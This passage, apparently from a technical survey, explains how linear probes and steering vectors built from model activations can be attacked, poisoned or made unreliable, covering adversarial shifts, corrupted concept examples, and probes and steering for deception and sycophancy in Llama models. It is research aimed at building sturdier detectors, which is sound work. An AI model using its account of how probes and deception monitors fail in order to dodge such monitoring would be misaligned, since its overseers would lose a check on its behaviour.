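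The evidence for comparing layers is preliminary because it comes from a few pictures. The "sphere" probes also worked better in later layers even without an attack, so the early probe's score may have stayed steady only because that probe was bad at detecting spheres. Subtle attacks may also be harder to spot by comparing layers. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that strong attacks replaced some of the main concepts in image networks' activations, while the attack that altered the pictures least replaced the fewest.

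### Adversarial examples in the training set

A developer can add examples that fool the current probe to the training set and train the probe again. In the example with 102 points, the positive at (1, −0.6) fools the max-margin probe, which gives it a score proportional to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Suppose the developer labels it correctly and also adds its mirror image, a negative at (−1, 0.6). The max-margin probe now has to satisfy

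0.5w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 0.6w₂ ≥ 1.

The shortest w that does so is about (1.23, 0.38), which is 17 degrees off the concept axis instead of 63. Flipping a positive at (1, 0) now takes a nuisance shift of 3.2 instead of 0.5.

Suppose the developer instead adds an example at (−0.2, 0.8). Its concept coordinate is negative, but the original probe classifies it as positive. If the developer keeps the probe's label and adds the mirror image with the opposite label, the max-margin direction becomes (1, 4), which is 76 degrees from the concept axis. A nuisance shift of just over 0.25 can then make the probe misclassify the positive example at (1, 0).

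| Added pair | Max-margin | Logistic, default penalty | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63° | 14° | 0.4° |
| (1, −0.6) and mirror image, labelled correctly | 17° | 9° | 0.2° |
| (−0.2, 0.8) and mirror image, labelled wrongly | 76° | 28° | 0.7° |

The problem is the second pair's labels, not its position. With the correct labels, the same two activations would bring the max-margin direction to within 10 degrees of the concept axis, on the other side.

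**Adversarial training** automates this process. At each step, it replaces every training example with the worst version an attacker could produce within a fixed limit, and keeps the original label. *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) applies a related idea to concept directions in image networks, altering both the concept pictures and the random pictures before computing the direction.

The effect of adversarial examples on a linear probe depends on which shifts are allowed. If shifts of a given length are allowed in any direction, every example can move equally far towards the boundary. The same boundary still has the largest margin, so the max-margin direction in the 102-point example remains 63 degrees from the concept axis, as long as the shifts are shorter than the margin of 1.12. If only nuisance shifts of up to 0.6 are allowed, the angle falls to 39 degrees. With nuisance shifts of up to 1,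 the direction lies exactly along the concept axis.

The improvement therefore comes from knowing that nuisance changes leave the label unchanged. A developer seldom knows which directions in a language model's activations are nuisance directions, so it is easier to apply this knowledge to the text, for instance by rewriting an honest reply in a different tone and keeping its label.

### Altering the concept examples

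A few adversarial examples barely change the mean difference, but using it offers no protection against an attacker who can alter all the positives. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, studied this threat for the method of Kim and colleagues, which measures how much a concept matters to an image network. They point out that people collect a small set of concept pictures once and reuse it many times, so altering it can distort many later explanations.

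In their main example, the concept was "striped" and the class was "zebra". They trained 70 linear classifiers, each to separate the same 40 pictures of striped textures from a different set of 50 random pictures. They then measured how strongly the network's confidence in "zebra" depended on each classifier's direction. For the attack, they changed each pixel value in the 40 striped pictures by at most about 3% of its range, leaving the network, the random pictures and the zebra pictures unchanged.

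| Striped pictures | Score for "zebra" across four layers |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.66–0.90 |
| With random noise | 0.61–0.67 |
| Altered by the attack | 0.17–0.44 |

An analyst who did not know about the attack would conclude that stripes matter much less to the network than they do. Before the attack, "striped" appeared more important for zebras than "dotted" did, but afterwards "dotted" appeared far more important in every layer that Brown and Kvinge compared. They could also make an irrelevant concept look important. After they altered pictures of corgis, the corgi direction appeared to contribute to the network's recognition of honeycombs.

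The alterations move the activations of the striped concept pictures towards the average activation of another set of pictures. If that set shows a different concept, the probe learns to separate that concept from the random pictures, and its direction turns towards it. If the set consists of unrelated pictures, the activations lose much of what distinguished them as striped.

Averaging does not cancel the shift when all the positives move in the same direction. If a share φ of the positives shifts by a vector v, the mean of all the positives shifts by φv. For example, with 50 positives at (3, 0) and 50 negatives at (−3, 0), moving one positive to (0, 3) turns the mean difference by 0.6 degrees, while moving all 50 there turns it by 45 degrees.

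The attack did not require access to the network under study. Pictures altered using InceptionV1 also lowered the scores in MobileNetV2 and in a vision transformer, except in one of the transformer's blocks. The attack was also hard to spot by inspecting the direction, because the pictures Brown and Kvinge generated to match the altered directions still looked like the original concept, though with strange colours.

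The effect varied with the class, concept and layer. For "scaly" and green snakes, the score at one layer fell only slightly. For stripes, random noise explains part of the result. At the layer with the highest original score, noise alone lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.62, which shows that the method is fragile even without an attacker. At the other three layers, noise lowered the score by at most 0.08, so the attack accounts for most of the fall there.

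The choice of negative examples is another weak point. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, note that it is rather arbitrary but can strongly affect the direction. This follows from the formula μ₊ − μ₋, in which a shift in the negative mean changes the direction as much as a shift of the same size in the positive mean. They also devised an attack that manipulates the direction so that a concept appears to raise or lower the scores of chosen classes. The attack works on activations, and they present it as a worst case, so it does not show that choosing realistic pictures could produce the same result.

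If an attacker can corrupt only some of the examples, a more robust average can help. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tests this for the mean-difference directions used to steer language models. If the original examples follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in every direction, and an attacker changes a fraction ε of them, robust estimators with enough data can locate the mean to within roughly ε, however many dimensions there are. Of the estimators tested, one by Lee and Valiant was the most consistently effective.

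That guarantee is less useful when labels are scarce. With 10% of the examples corrupted, the error from corruption would be about 0.1, but in the example with 4,096 dimensions and 64 examples per class, sampling noise alone gives the mean difference an error of length 11. Robust averaging would still remove extreme outliers, but it could not make the direction accurate.

### Hard examples and robustness

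Borderline examples can improve a detector but may also make it easier to attack. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a simple linear classifier under adversarial training.

Their model contains normal and hard examples. Normal examples have a robust feature with mean η or −η, depending on the class, and many weak features with means βη or −βη. An attacker can shift any feature by ε, which is larger than βη but smaller than η, and so can reverse the weak features but not the robust one. Hard examples have a "memorization feature" instead of the robust feature. It is as strong as the robust feature on the training set but only as strong as a weak one on new data.

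Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight. It divides the weight between the robust feature and the memorization feature in proportion to the numbers of normal and hard examples. Lee and colleagues prove that as the number of hard examples grows, accuracy on new hard examples rises without an attack but falls under one. Accuracy on normal examples falls with or without an attack.

For example, let η = 2, βη = 0.5 and ε = 1, and let the classifier have an offset of 0.5. If the training set goes from having a quarter as many hard examples as normal ones to having equally many, accuracy on new hard examples rises from 53% to 65% without an attack, but falls from 47% to 35% under attack. The classifier now relies more on a feature that is weakly informative on new data and that the attacker can reverse.

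This result depends on a nonzero offset. In Lee and colleagues' formulas, the number of hard examples affects accuracy only by changing the size of the weights relative to the offset. If the offset is zero, as one would expect from symmetric classes, adding hard examples does not change accuracy. The theorem therefore illustrates a possible trade-off, but it is weak evidence about the size of that trade-off in any real probe.

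They also prove that an attack widens the gap between the gradients of hard and easy examples. Suppose a hard example has a margin of 0.5 and an easy one a margin of 5, and an attack lowers both by 1. The hard example's pull on the probe rises from 0.38 to 0.62 and the easy one's from 0.007 to 0.018, so the gap grows from 0.37 to 0.60. But a probe's direction depends on the ratio between the pulls, which falls from 56 to 35, so this effect alone would not turn a linear probe's direction further towards the hard examples.

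Lee and colleagues trained deep networks to classify the small pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. During adversarial training, they removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest of the 50,000 training pictures.

| Training pictures removed | Accuracy on normal pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.3% | 49.7% |
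| 10,000 hardest | 84.7% | 53.4% |

Removing the hard pictures made the network more robust but less accurate, as the theorem would suggest. The network also seemed to memorise the hard pictures it was trained on. Under attack, its accuracy on the 5,000 hardest pictures was up to 100% if they were in its training set and about 0% if they were not.

Unlike these networks, which learned their own features, a concept probe has to use a finished model's activations, but with few labels it can still memorise its training examples. Lee and colleagues' remedy could also apply to probes. They keep hard examples but give them softer labels, similar to those that record annotators' uncertainty, and soften the labels more for harder examples.

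### Adversarial data for language-model probes

Developers of language-model probes mostly use the simpler method of adding difficult text to the training set. Kramár and colleagues include harmless prompts that resemble cyberattacks, so that talk about hacking does not by itself predict the label. Checkervarty's ten rounds of adversarial conversations helped instruction-following probes most. For each conversation that fooled the probe, Checkervarty had a language model make a minimal edit that gave it the opposite label. Adding both versions separates the concept from whatever misled the probe, as does the pair at (1, −0.6) and (−1, 0.6).

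Training on adversarial examples can also help or hurt probes in language models. Checkervarty compared probes trained with and without the pooled conversations that several attacking models had found. When three attackers were given only the concept's definition, adding their conversations lowered the AUROC of high-stakes probes by 0.12. For instruction-following probes, adding pooled conversations raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03, or by 0.04 to 0.10 when the attackers were also given a description of the test conversations.

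Wrong labels could explain some of the harm, though Checkervarty did not test this. An attack counted as successful when the probe disagreed with a language-model judge, and either could be wrong. If the probe is wrong on 10% of conversations and the judge on 2%, independently of each other, they disagree on 11.6% of conversations. The judge is wrong in about 16% of those disagreements, compared with 2% of all conversations. If the probe's error rate falls to 2%, the judge is wrong in half of the disagreements.

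Checkervarty reduced this risk by keeping only conversations the judge was confident about, but a confident judge can still be wrong. Each round added only 10 to 60 successful attacks, so a developer could reread them all.

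## Steering experiments: adding the probe's direction

An attacker who can edit activations shifts one across a probe's boundary to change the probe's verdict. Steering makes the same kind of shift to change what the model does:

h ← h + αv.

Steering adds αv to an activation h, where v is a direction estimated from labelled examples and α sets the strength. Most researchers do this for every token at one layer or several neighbouring ones, and the model computes its later layers from the shifted activations.

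### Calibrating the strength

A probe's weights have no natural length for steering, since doubling w and b leaves every classification the same. The mean difference μ₊ − μ₋ does have a natural length, because adding it with α = 1 moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one.

Only the difference between the two class averages, μ₊ − μ₋, points in a direction that can move the negative average μ₋ exactly onto the positive average μ₊. Marks and Tegmark therefore scale each direction to a vector v so that its own probe w gives μ₋ + v the same score as μ₊, that is, w·(μ₋ + v) = w·μ₊. A direction poorly aligned with the concept's can meet this condition while barely changing the concept.

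In the example with 102 points, the concept lies along (1, 0) and the max-margin direction is (1, 2), which is 63 degrees off. Each unit step in the max-margin direction moves an activation by 0.45 along the concept direction and 0.89 along the nuisance direction. The class means are about 5.9 apart. Adding (1.2, 2.4) to the average negative example gives it the same probe score as the average positive one, but raises its concept coordinate only from −2.95 to −1.75.

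Under this rule, adding a direction θ degrees off the concept axis moves the concept by cos²θ times the class gap. The table uses three angles from the earlier experiment with the ridge penalty. Its last column gives the side effect when α is raised until the concept moves by the full gap.

| Angle from concept axis | Concept moved (share of gap) | Nuisance moved (share of gap) | Nuisance moved for a full concept shift |
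|---|---|---|---|
| 14° | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 40° | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 63° | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 |

A comparison at α = 1 therefore can't distinguish a direction with bad side effects from one that just needs a larger α. Scaling every direction to length 1, as *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) does, equalises the size of the shift but not its effect on the concept. Tuning α separately for each direction and comparing the best results, including side effects, is fairer.

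### Steering LLaMA towards true answers

The earliest evidence that an accurate probe can give a poor steering direction comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). Li and colleagues used LLaMA-7B and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each layer of the model contains attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers trained a logistic probe on every head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and the best probe classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly. They then steered the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, testing several directions for the shift.

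They measured α in standard deviations of the activations along the direction and searched for the best value for each direction. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by always answering "I have no comment". The last column shows how much steering changes the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

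| Direction | Best α | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Change on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 0.02 |
| Logistic | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |

The mean difference steers the model better even when each direction is added at its own best strength, so too small a step can't explain the logistic direction's weaker result. It also disturbs the model's other predictions more than four times as much.

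These shifts are very large. The standard deviation covers both classes, so it is at least about half the distance between the class means along the probe's direction. An α of 20 therefore moves an activation by at least about ten times that distance. Marks and Tegmark shift activations by the distance itself, so neither set of results shows what happens at the steering strength used in the other.

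Few labels were enough. Li and colleagues chose the number of heads and α using 81 questions, and truthfulness levelled off early as they added training questions. The same vectors also improved multiple-choice accuracy on three datasets that they had not used for training or tuning:

- **Natural Questions**, which contains real search queries, from 46.6% to 51.3%.
- **TriviaQA**, from 89.6% to 91.1%.
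- **MMLU**, an exam covering 57 subjects, from 35.7% to 40.2%.

Putting examples in the prompt scored 49.5% and steering scored 43.5% when both methods could use only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions. Combining them scored 51.4%.

### Changing a model's verdict on a statement

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a direction learned from one kind of statement would change a model's true-or-false output for another kind. They trained probes on statements about cities or about which of two numbers is larger. They then prompted LLaMA-2 models with a Spanish word and a right or wrong translation, followed by "This statement is:", and added or subtracted the probe's direction at the end of the statement.

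Their measure is the normalised indirect effect (NIE). Let D be the probability of the answer TRUE minus that of FALSE, averaged over statements. For steering false statements towards true,

NIE = (D for steered false − D for false) / (D for true − D for false).

If D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.3 for steered false ones, the NIE is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An NIE of 0 means steering has no effect, and 1 means the model labels the steered false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The table gives the NIE for steering false statements towards true.

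| Training data | 13B: logistic | 13B: mean difference | 70B: logistic | 70B: mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so the gap in the 13-billion-parameter model is striking. Part of the gap may come from the calibration. If the logistic direction were 60 degrees from the mean difference, adding it would move activations only a quarter as far along the mean difference as adding the mean difference itself.

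The gap is also much smaller in the larger model. Averaged over the four truth datasets, the NIE is 0.58 for logistic regression and 0.68 for the mean difference. For steering true statements towards false, the averages are 0.99 and 0.97, so the mean difference has no advantage.

The last row shows that a high NIE may not mean the direction represents truth. The probes in that row learned to tell likely from unlikely endings of text that states no facts, and they do worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. Steering with their mean difference still changes the model's verdict on Spanish words almost as well as steering with one trained on cities. For these translations, truth and text probability correlate at 0.95, so the test can't show which of the two the direction represents. Steering on the negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would be more informative.

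Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes better at classifying the Spanish statements but lowered the mean difference's NIE in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this.

### Three behaviours in one model

The evidence for a split between detecting and steering came from different models, behaviours and measures. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, therefore ran every combination through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data covered three behaviours:

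- **Deception.** The assistant states 306 unfinished true facts under honest and deceptive system prompts, as in the instruction-pair probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- **High-stakes situations.** GPT-4o wrote user requests in which much or little depends on the response.
- **Sycophancy.** A professor states a belief and asks for the assistant's view. The reply counts as sycophantic if it agrees with a false claim. The negative examples include corrections and, in 29% of cases, agreement with a true claim.

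The probes were logistic and mean-difference directions, fitted to the last token's activation or to the average activation over tokens, and an attention probe. The table gives AUROC. For each behaviour, the "same" column uses held-out data made like the training set, and the columns after it use out-of-distribution data.

| Probe | Deception: same | AI Liar | Roleplaying | High-stakes: same | Real conversations | Sycophancy: same | Arithmetic |
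|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.885 | 0.687 | 0.976 | 0.879 |
| Mean difference, average | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.962 | 0.737 | 0.928 | 0.802 |
| Logistic, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.968 | 0.686 | 0.975 | 0.847 |
| Logistic, average | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.993 | 0.774 | 0.970 | 0.825 |
| Attention | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.996 | 0.755 | 0.974 | 0.861 |

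AI Liar has only 54 examples. As in the training data, the same answer can be honest or deceptive depending on the system prompt. In Roleplaying, the honest and deceptive answers have different text, and every probe does much worse than on AI Liar.

For steering, Bajwa and Poesio used the three directions that draw on all the tokens. They refitted each direction at five neighbouring layers and added it at all five. Like Marks and Tegmark, they calibrated α = 1 to one class gap. Because each layer passes its activation on to the next, the five shifts can add up to several gaps, which may be why the text often broke down at α = 2.

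They measured the result in two ways. In one test, the model read a transcript without the behaviour and answered YES or NO to whether the behaviour was present. These answers give an NIE. In the other, the model wrote its own reply while steered, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the behaviour from 1 to 10. The table shows both measures at α = 1, but gives ratings only for the mean difference.

| Test data | NIE: mean difference | NIE: logistic | NIE: attention | Rating, unsteered | Rating, steered |
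|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception: same | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.20 | – | – |
| AI Liar | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Roleplaying | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.09 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| High-stakes: same | 1.54 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Real conversations | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy: same | −0.53 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| Arithmetic | −0.92 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 9.4 |

For **deception and high-stakes situations**, as expected, the logistic probe that averages over tokens is the best detector overall out of distribution, but steering with the mean difference changes the model's judgement most. The detection result is much less clear than the steering result, because the confidence intervals of the two averaging probes overlap on Roleplaying and the mean difference detects slightly better on AI Liar. Bajwa and Poesio also chose the steering layers by the mean difference's NIE,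 which favours it somewhat.

The pattern appears to reverse for **sycophancy**, where the mean difference at the last token is the best detector and the attention probe's direction steers most consistently. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this partly to the data, in which a sycophantic reply and a correction share most of their words and differ mainly in the last one, so averaging over tokens dilutes the difference.

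The reversal mostly disappears among probes with the same pooling. Of those that average over tokens, logistic regression still detects sycophancy better, at 0.825 against 0.802 on arithmetic. At α = 2, the mean difference still moves the model's judgement further on data like the training set, with an NIE of 0.68 against 0.07, although at α = 1 it moves the judgement the wrong way. Nobody steered with the last-token mean difference, the best detector, so this experiment doesn't show whether it would also steer best.

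The logistic direction for deception sometimes works backwards. At α = −2, which should make a transcript look more honest, its NIE is 0.37. This reversal can come from cancelling an unrelated feature, but not from taking too short a step. In the earlier example with activations (t + f, f), adding the best detector, (1, −1), raises the concept t by 2 and lowers the unrelated feature f by 1. If the model's answer depends on t + 3f, that sum falls by 1 instead of rising.

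### Judging a transcript and writing a reply

Changes in the model's judgement often did not carry over to what it wrote. On the real conversations, adding the mean difference at α = 2 gave an NIE of 1.34, so the model judged low-stakes conversations to be higher-stakes than the real high-stakes ones. Yet the rating of its replies rose only from 1.7 to 2.4, while their coherence fell from 6.2 to 3.9. With 24 replies at each setting, changes of less than a point could easily be noise.

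The reverse happened for sycophancy. Adding the mean difference at α = 1 on arithmetic made the model less likely to call a transcript sycophantic, but its own replies scored 9.4 for sycophancy. They scored 1.1 at α = 0.5 and 1.0 at α = 2, where the text was incoherent. The score would spike like this if the model had started to repeat the user's words. Bajwa and Poesio note that they did not check whether their probes detect such echoing instead of sycophancy.

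An NIE can also be large because its denominator, the difference between the unsteered model's answers to high-stakes and low-stakes requests, is small. On high-stakes data like the training set, the mean difference produced NIEs from −4.30 to 1.57, a spread of 5.87. The probability of YES minus the probability of NO can only range from −1 to 1, so this spread corresponds to a change of at most 2, and the denominator is at most 0.34. An NIE of 1.54 is therefore a change of no more than about 0.5 in that probability difference.

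Judgement and behaviour moved together in one case. On the same high-stakes data, raising α to 2 increased the rating from 4.1 to 7.5, though coherence fell from 4.2 to 3.4.

The best layers for detecting a concept and for steering also differed in some cases. Probes detected deception best at layer 12, within the range where steering worked best (layers 11 to 15). They detected high-stakes situations best at layer 20 and sycophancy best at layer 19, but steering for both worked best at layers 6 to 10. By layer 20, the model may already have used much of the information that the probe reads. A developer who steers at the probe's best layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the direction has no effect, when it was only added too late.

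### Is the mean difference the best choice?

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that it is optimal in one sense. Suppose the data come in pairs, and d = h₊ − h₋ is the difference between a pair's activations. Adding v to the negative activation leaves an expected squared error of

E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖²,

where d̄ is the mean of d. Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v is the mean difference.

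This result concerns distances between activations, not behaviour. The error counts every difference within a pair equally, so if the positive replies are longer, the optimal vector includes a component for length. It may also include large changes that later layers ignore.

Their explanation of how classifiers go wrong is more useful. When training starts with weights near zero, the first gradient step points close to the difference between the class means, because every example contributes about equally to the gradient. Later steps can turn the direction away from that difference, especially when there are few examples.

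They compared the methods on two-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal, corrigibility (accepting correction) and wealth seeking, using a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. Averaged over the behaviours, steering with the mean difference produced the intended answer 75% of the time, compared with 57% for a classifier's direction. The gap was widest for self-awareness, at 80% against 36%. They tuned each vector's strength, but only up to three times its length. The classifier's vector is one standard deviation long, so this limit may have reduced its success rate where its direction was far from the mean difference.

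A third method, which takes the first principal component of the pair differences (the direction in which they vary most), averaged 53%. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the differences would have no variation and this method would give no direction, even though the mean difference would equal that vector exactly.

*AxBench* (2025) gives the clearest example of methods that detect concepts equally well but differ in how well they steer. It trains each method on 144 examples per concept, then measures how well the method detects the concept and how well it makes a model include the concept in its answers. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently, so a method that adds the concept but breaks the text scores low.

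| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | – | 0.894 |

Adding the mean difference steers the model more than twice as well as adding the probe's direction, although both are computed from the same examples and have the same AUROC. Asking for the concept in the prompt works far better than either, so steering is hard to justify when a developer can do that. Steering is more interesting where prompts are unreliable, for instance when a model might be withholding information.

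The mean difference usually steers best, but Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) report the main exception in *Aggregate and conquer*. They fit a nonlinear classifier to the activations at each layer and calculate how its prediction changes around each training example. They use these sensitivities to reweight the classifier's distances between activations, then repeat the process. They steer with the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive overall.

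In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were asked to restate Python programs while being steered towards JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the nonlinear method's outputs highest, and rated those from linear and logistic regression above those from the mean difference. The ratings seem trustworthy, since 14 of 15 top-rated programs ran and passed their tests. For translation between human languages, however, all the methods did about equally well. The mean difference is still a good default, but it isn't always the best method.

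In the same work, Beaglehole and colleagues say that 64 labelled prompts per concept can be enough for the nonlinear method. Their benchmarks for detecting hallucinations used hundreds or thousands, so those scores don't test the claim. In Llama-3.1-8B, the nonlinear probe outperformed a logistic probe mainly when the data changed. With one layer each, the nonlinear probe was 91.6% accurate on made-up answers to questions, and the logistic probe was 92.8% accurate. When they transferred the directions to hallucinations in general, accuracy was 82.0% for the nonlinear probe and 71.0% for the logistic one. Combining several layers reduced that gap to about two percentage points.

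### Why the same vector helps some examples and harms others

Steering can improve the average result while backfiring on many examples. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun computed a mean difference from 250 pairs in Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested it on 500 other questions. Braun measured how much steering changed the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour, and counted an example as anti-steerable if that preference fell.

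Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would be reliably steerable:

- **Directional agreement** is the average cosine between each pair's own difference and the steering vector.
- **Separability** is how little the positive and negative activations overlap along the steering vector, compared with their spread.

Both take little compute and can be calculated before steering. Braun also wrote the training prompts in seven ways, which produced clearly different directions for the same behaviour. These directions steered about equally well on average, and mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. The wording of the prompts is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that some behaviours are hard to steer.

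Braun concludes that the vectors fail because the model represents many behaviours nonlinearly, which a single direction approximates badly. This is possible, but low directional agreement has simpler explanations. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the final letter, A or B, and the behaviour corresponds to A in some questions and B in others. Each difference in activations is roughly v + u or v − u, where v represents the behaviour and u the change of letter. With equal numbers of each, u cancels and the average is v, even though the individual differences point in different directions.

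If u is at right angles to v and twice as long, every pair has a cosine of only 0.45 with the steering vector, even though the behaviour is perfectly linear. If u has about the same length in every dataset, directional agreement measures how strongly the model represents the behaviour. Weakly represented behaviours would plausibly be harder to steer.

### Small samples, skewed data or several directions

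Sampling noise alone probably causes few of these failures, at least for the mean difference. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 64 examples per class, the estimated direction is 55 degrees off, but the estimate still contains the full difference between the class means. Adding it once therefore moves an activation by that difference, plus a random error. The error has a length of about 11, compared with 64 for the ordinary noise in an activation.

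Random shifts also seem fairly harmless. Li and colleagues found that a random direction at α = 20 hardly changed the model's truthfulness or its predictions on web text. This would explain why 81 questions were enough for them, even though the same number of examples can leave a direction's angle poorly determined. Errors in the direction are more of a concern when a few noisy dimensions dominate the activations, because the errors then fall on features that the model may use. They are also more of a concern with a weakly penalised classifier, since a few borderline examples can determine its direction.

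Skewed training data are a more convincing explanation. Adding the likelihood vector changed verdicts on Spanish words because likely translations are nearly always true, and which pooling method worked depended on the template of the sycophancy replies. More examples from the same source would not have fixed either problem.

Training data can also capture the wrong part of a behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio trained their high-stakes probes on requests that describe serious situations. A model may use different directions to recognise that a user's situation is serious and to treat it as serious in a reply. A vector trained on activations from replies that express urgency might work better for steering replies, though it could also pick up urgent wording.

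A second probe at right angles to the first can do better than chance even when the concept has only one direction. In the example with activations (t + f, f), the direction at right angles to the best detector still contains t. Li and colleagues concluded that truth occupies a subspace because their second probe, trained at right angles to the first, did better than chance. Since a single direction could give the same result, this is weaker evidence than it seems that concepts need more than one.

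There is some evidence that single directions can steer models much better than these methods do. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered models on the *AxBench* benchmark with sparse autoencoder features, which had done poorly in the original comparison. When they used labels to select the right features, they scored close to LoRA, which fine-tunes the model itself. At least for many of the benchmark's concepts, the weak results of probes and mean differences therefore come from how those methods choose a direction. Labels may be more useful for choosing among directions that the model is known to use than for estimating thousands of weights from scratch.

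Broad behaviours such as deception could still need several directions, because they combine cases that may have little in common inside the model. To test this, one could divide the training pairs into groups whose differences point in similar directions, compute a vector for each group, and try every vector on held-out examples where the common vector backfires. If each group's vector works on its own kind of example and fails on the others, the behaviour needs several directions. If one group's vector works everywhere, the other groups were contributing unrelated differences to the average.

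## Removing the direction, and training a model against a probe

Steering shows that a direction can change what a model does, but the model may never use that direction on its own. To test whether it does, researchers delete the direction from the activations while the model runs. If u is the direction scaled to length 1, the edit is

h ← h − (h·u)u,

which leaves every activation with a score of zero along u. This disables the probe that supplied the direction, but it need not remove the concept, as the GPT-2 gender experiment showed.

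### What a deleted direction leaves behind

In the earlier covariance example, the class means differ by (4, 0), a nuisance feature f adds the same amount to both dimensions, and the best filter is (1, −1). Removing the filter's direction from the activations leaves only their component along (1, 1). A new probe can still score activations by h₁ + h₂. The class means still differ by 4 on this score, and the variance within a class is 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 = 5. The new probe's AUROC is 0.90, compared with 0.998 for the original filter before the removal.

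Removing the mean-difference direction, (1, 0), leaves only the second dimension. That dimension has the same distribution in both classes, so every linear probe then has an AUROC of 0.5.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the class means are equal. This holds for every convex loss, including the logistic loss.

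One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. If the class means are equal, a linear probe has the same average score in both classes, so always guessing that score does at least as well as the probe. In the other half, a logistic probe starts at the best constant guess, where the gradient of its loss is proportional to μ₊ − μ₋. If the means differ, a small step along the mean difference lowers the loss.

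A linear edit that erases a concept must therefore delete the mean difference, but such edits can differ in what else they change. LEACE, the method that gives the paper its title, makes the smallest possible change on average. In the example, it subtracts the filter's score, h₁ − h₂, along the mean difference, which turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₂, h₂). Plain deletion gives (0, h₂). Both hide the concept equally well from a new linear probe, but LEACE's average squared change is 5 instead of 6. LEACE also keeps the contribution of f to the first dimension, which matters when the model keeps running because its later layers still use f there.

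### Limits of the theorem

A threshold can still separate most examples of two classes when the class means are equal. In the example with 102 points, deleting the mean difference puts the fifty ordinary positives at −0.02 and the fifty ordinary negatives at 0.02, while the two borderline examples land near 1 and −1. Because the means are equal, logistic regression returns a constant. But a threshold at zero sorts 100 of the 102 examples correctly, and ranking them by this coordinate gives an AUROC of 0.96. A little noise would hide such a small gap, but the example shows that the theorem applies to losses, not to accuracy or AUROC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AUROC.

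They also note that the guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. This is a serious limitation when labels are scarce. The table uses the earlier example, with 4,096 dimensions and class means eight standard deviations apart. It shows how well the best possible linear probe classifies new examples after the mean difference is estimated from a small sample and deleted.

| Examples per class used for the deletion | Accuracy of the best linear probe afterwards |
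|---|---|
| No deletion | 99.997% |
| 64 | 99.9% |
| 512 | 96% |
| 4,096 | 76% |
| 32,000 | 60% |

With 64 examples per class, the estimated direction is 55 degrees from the true one, so removing it leaves most of the true difference between the classes. Steering still works with an error this large, but deletion needs an accurate direction. Here, bringing classification accuracy close to chance takes hundreds of times as many labels.

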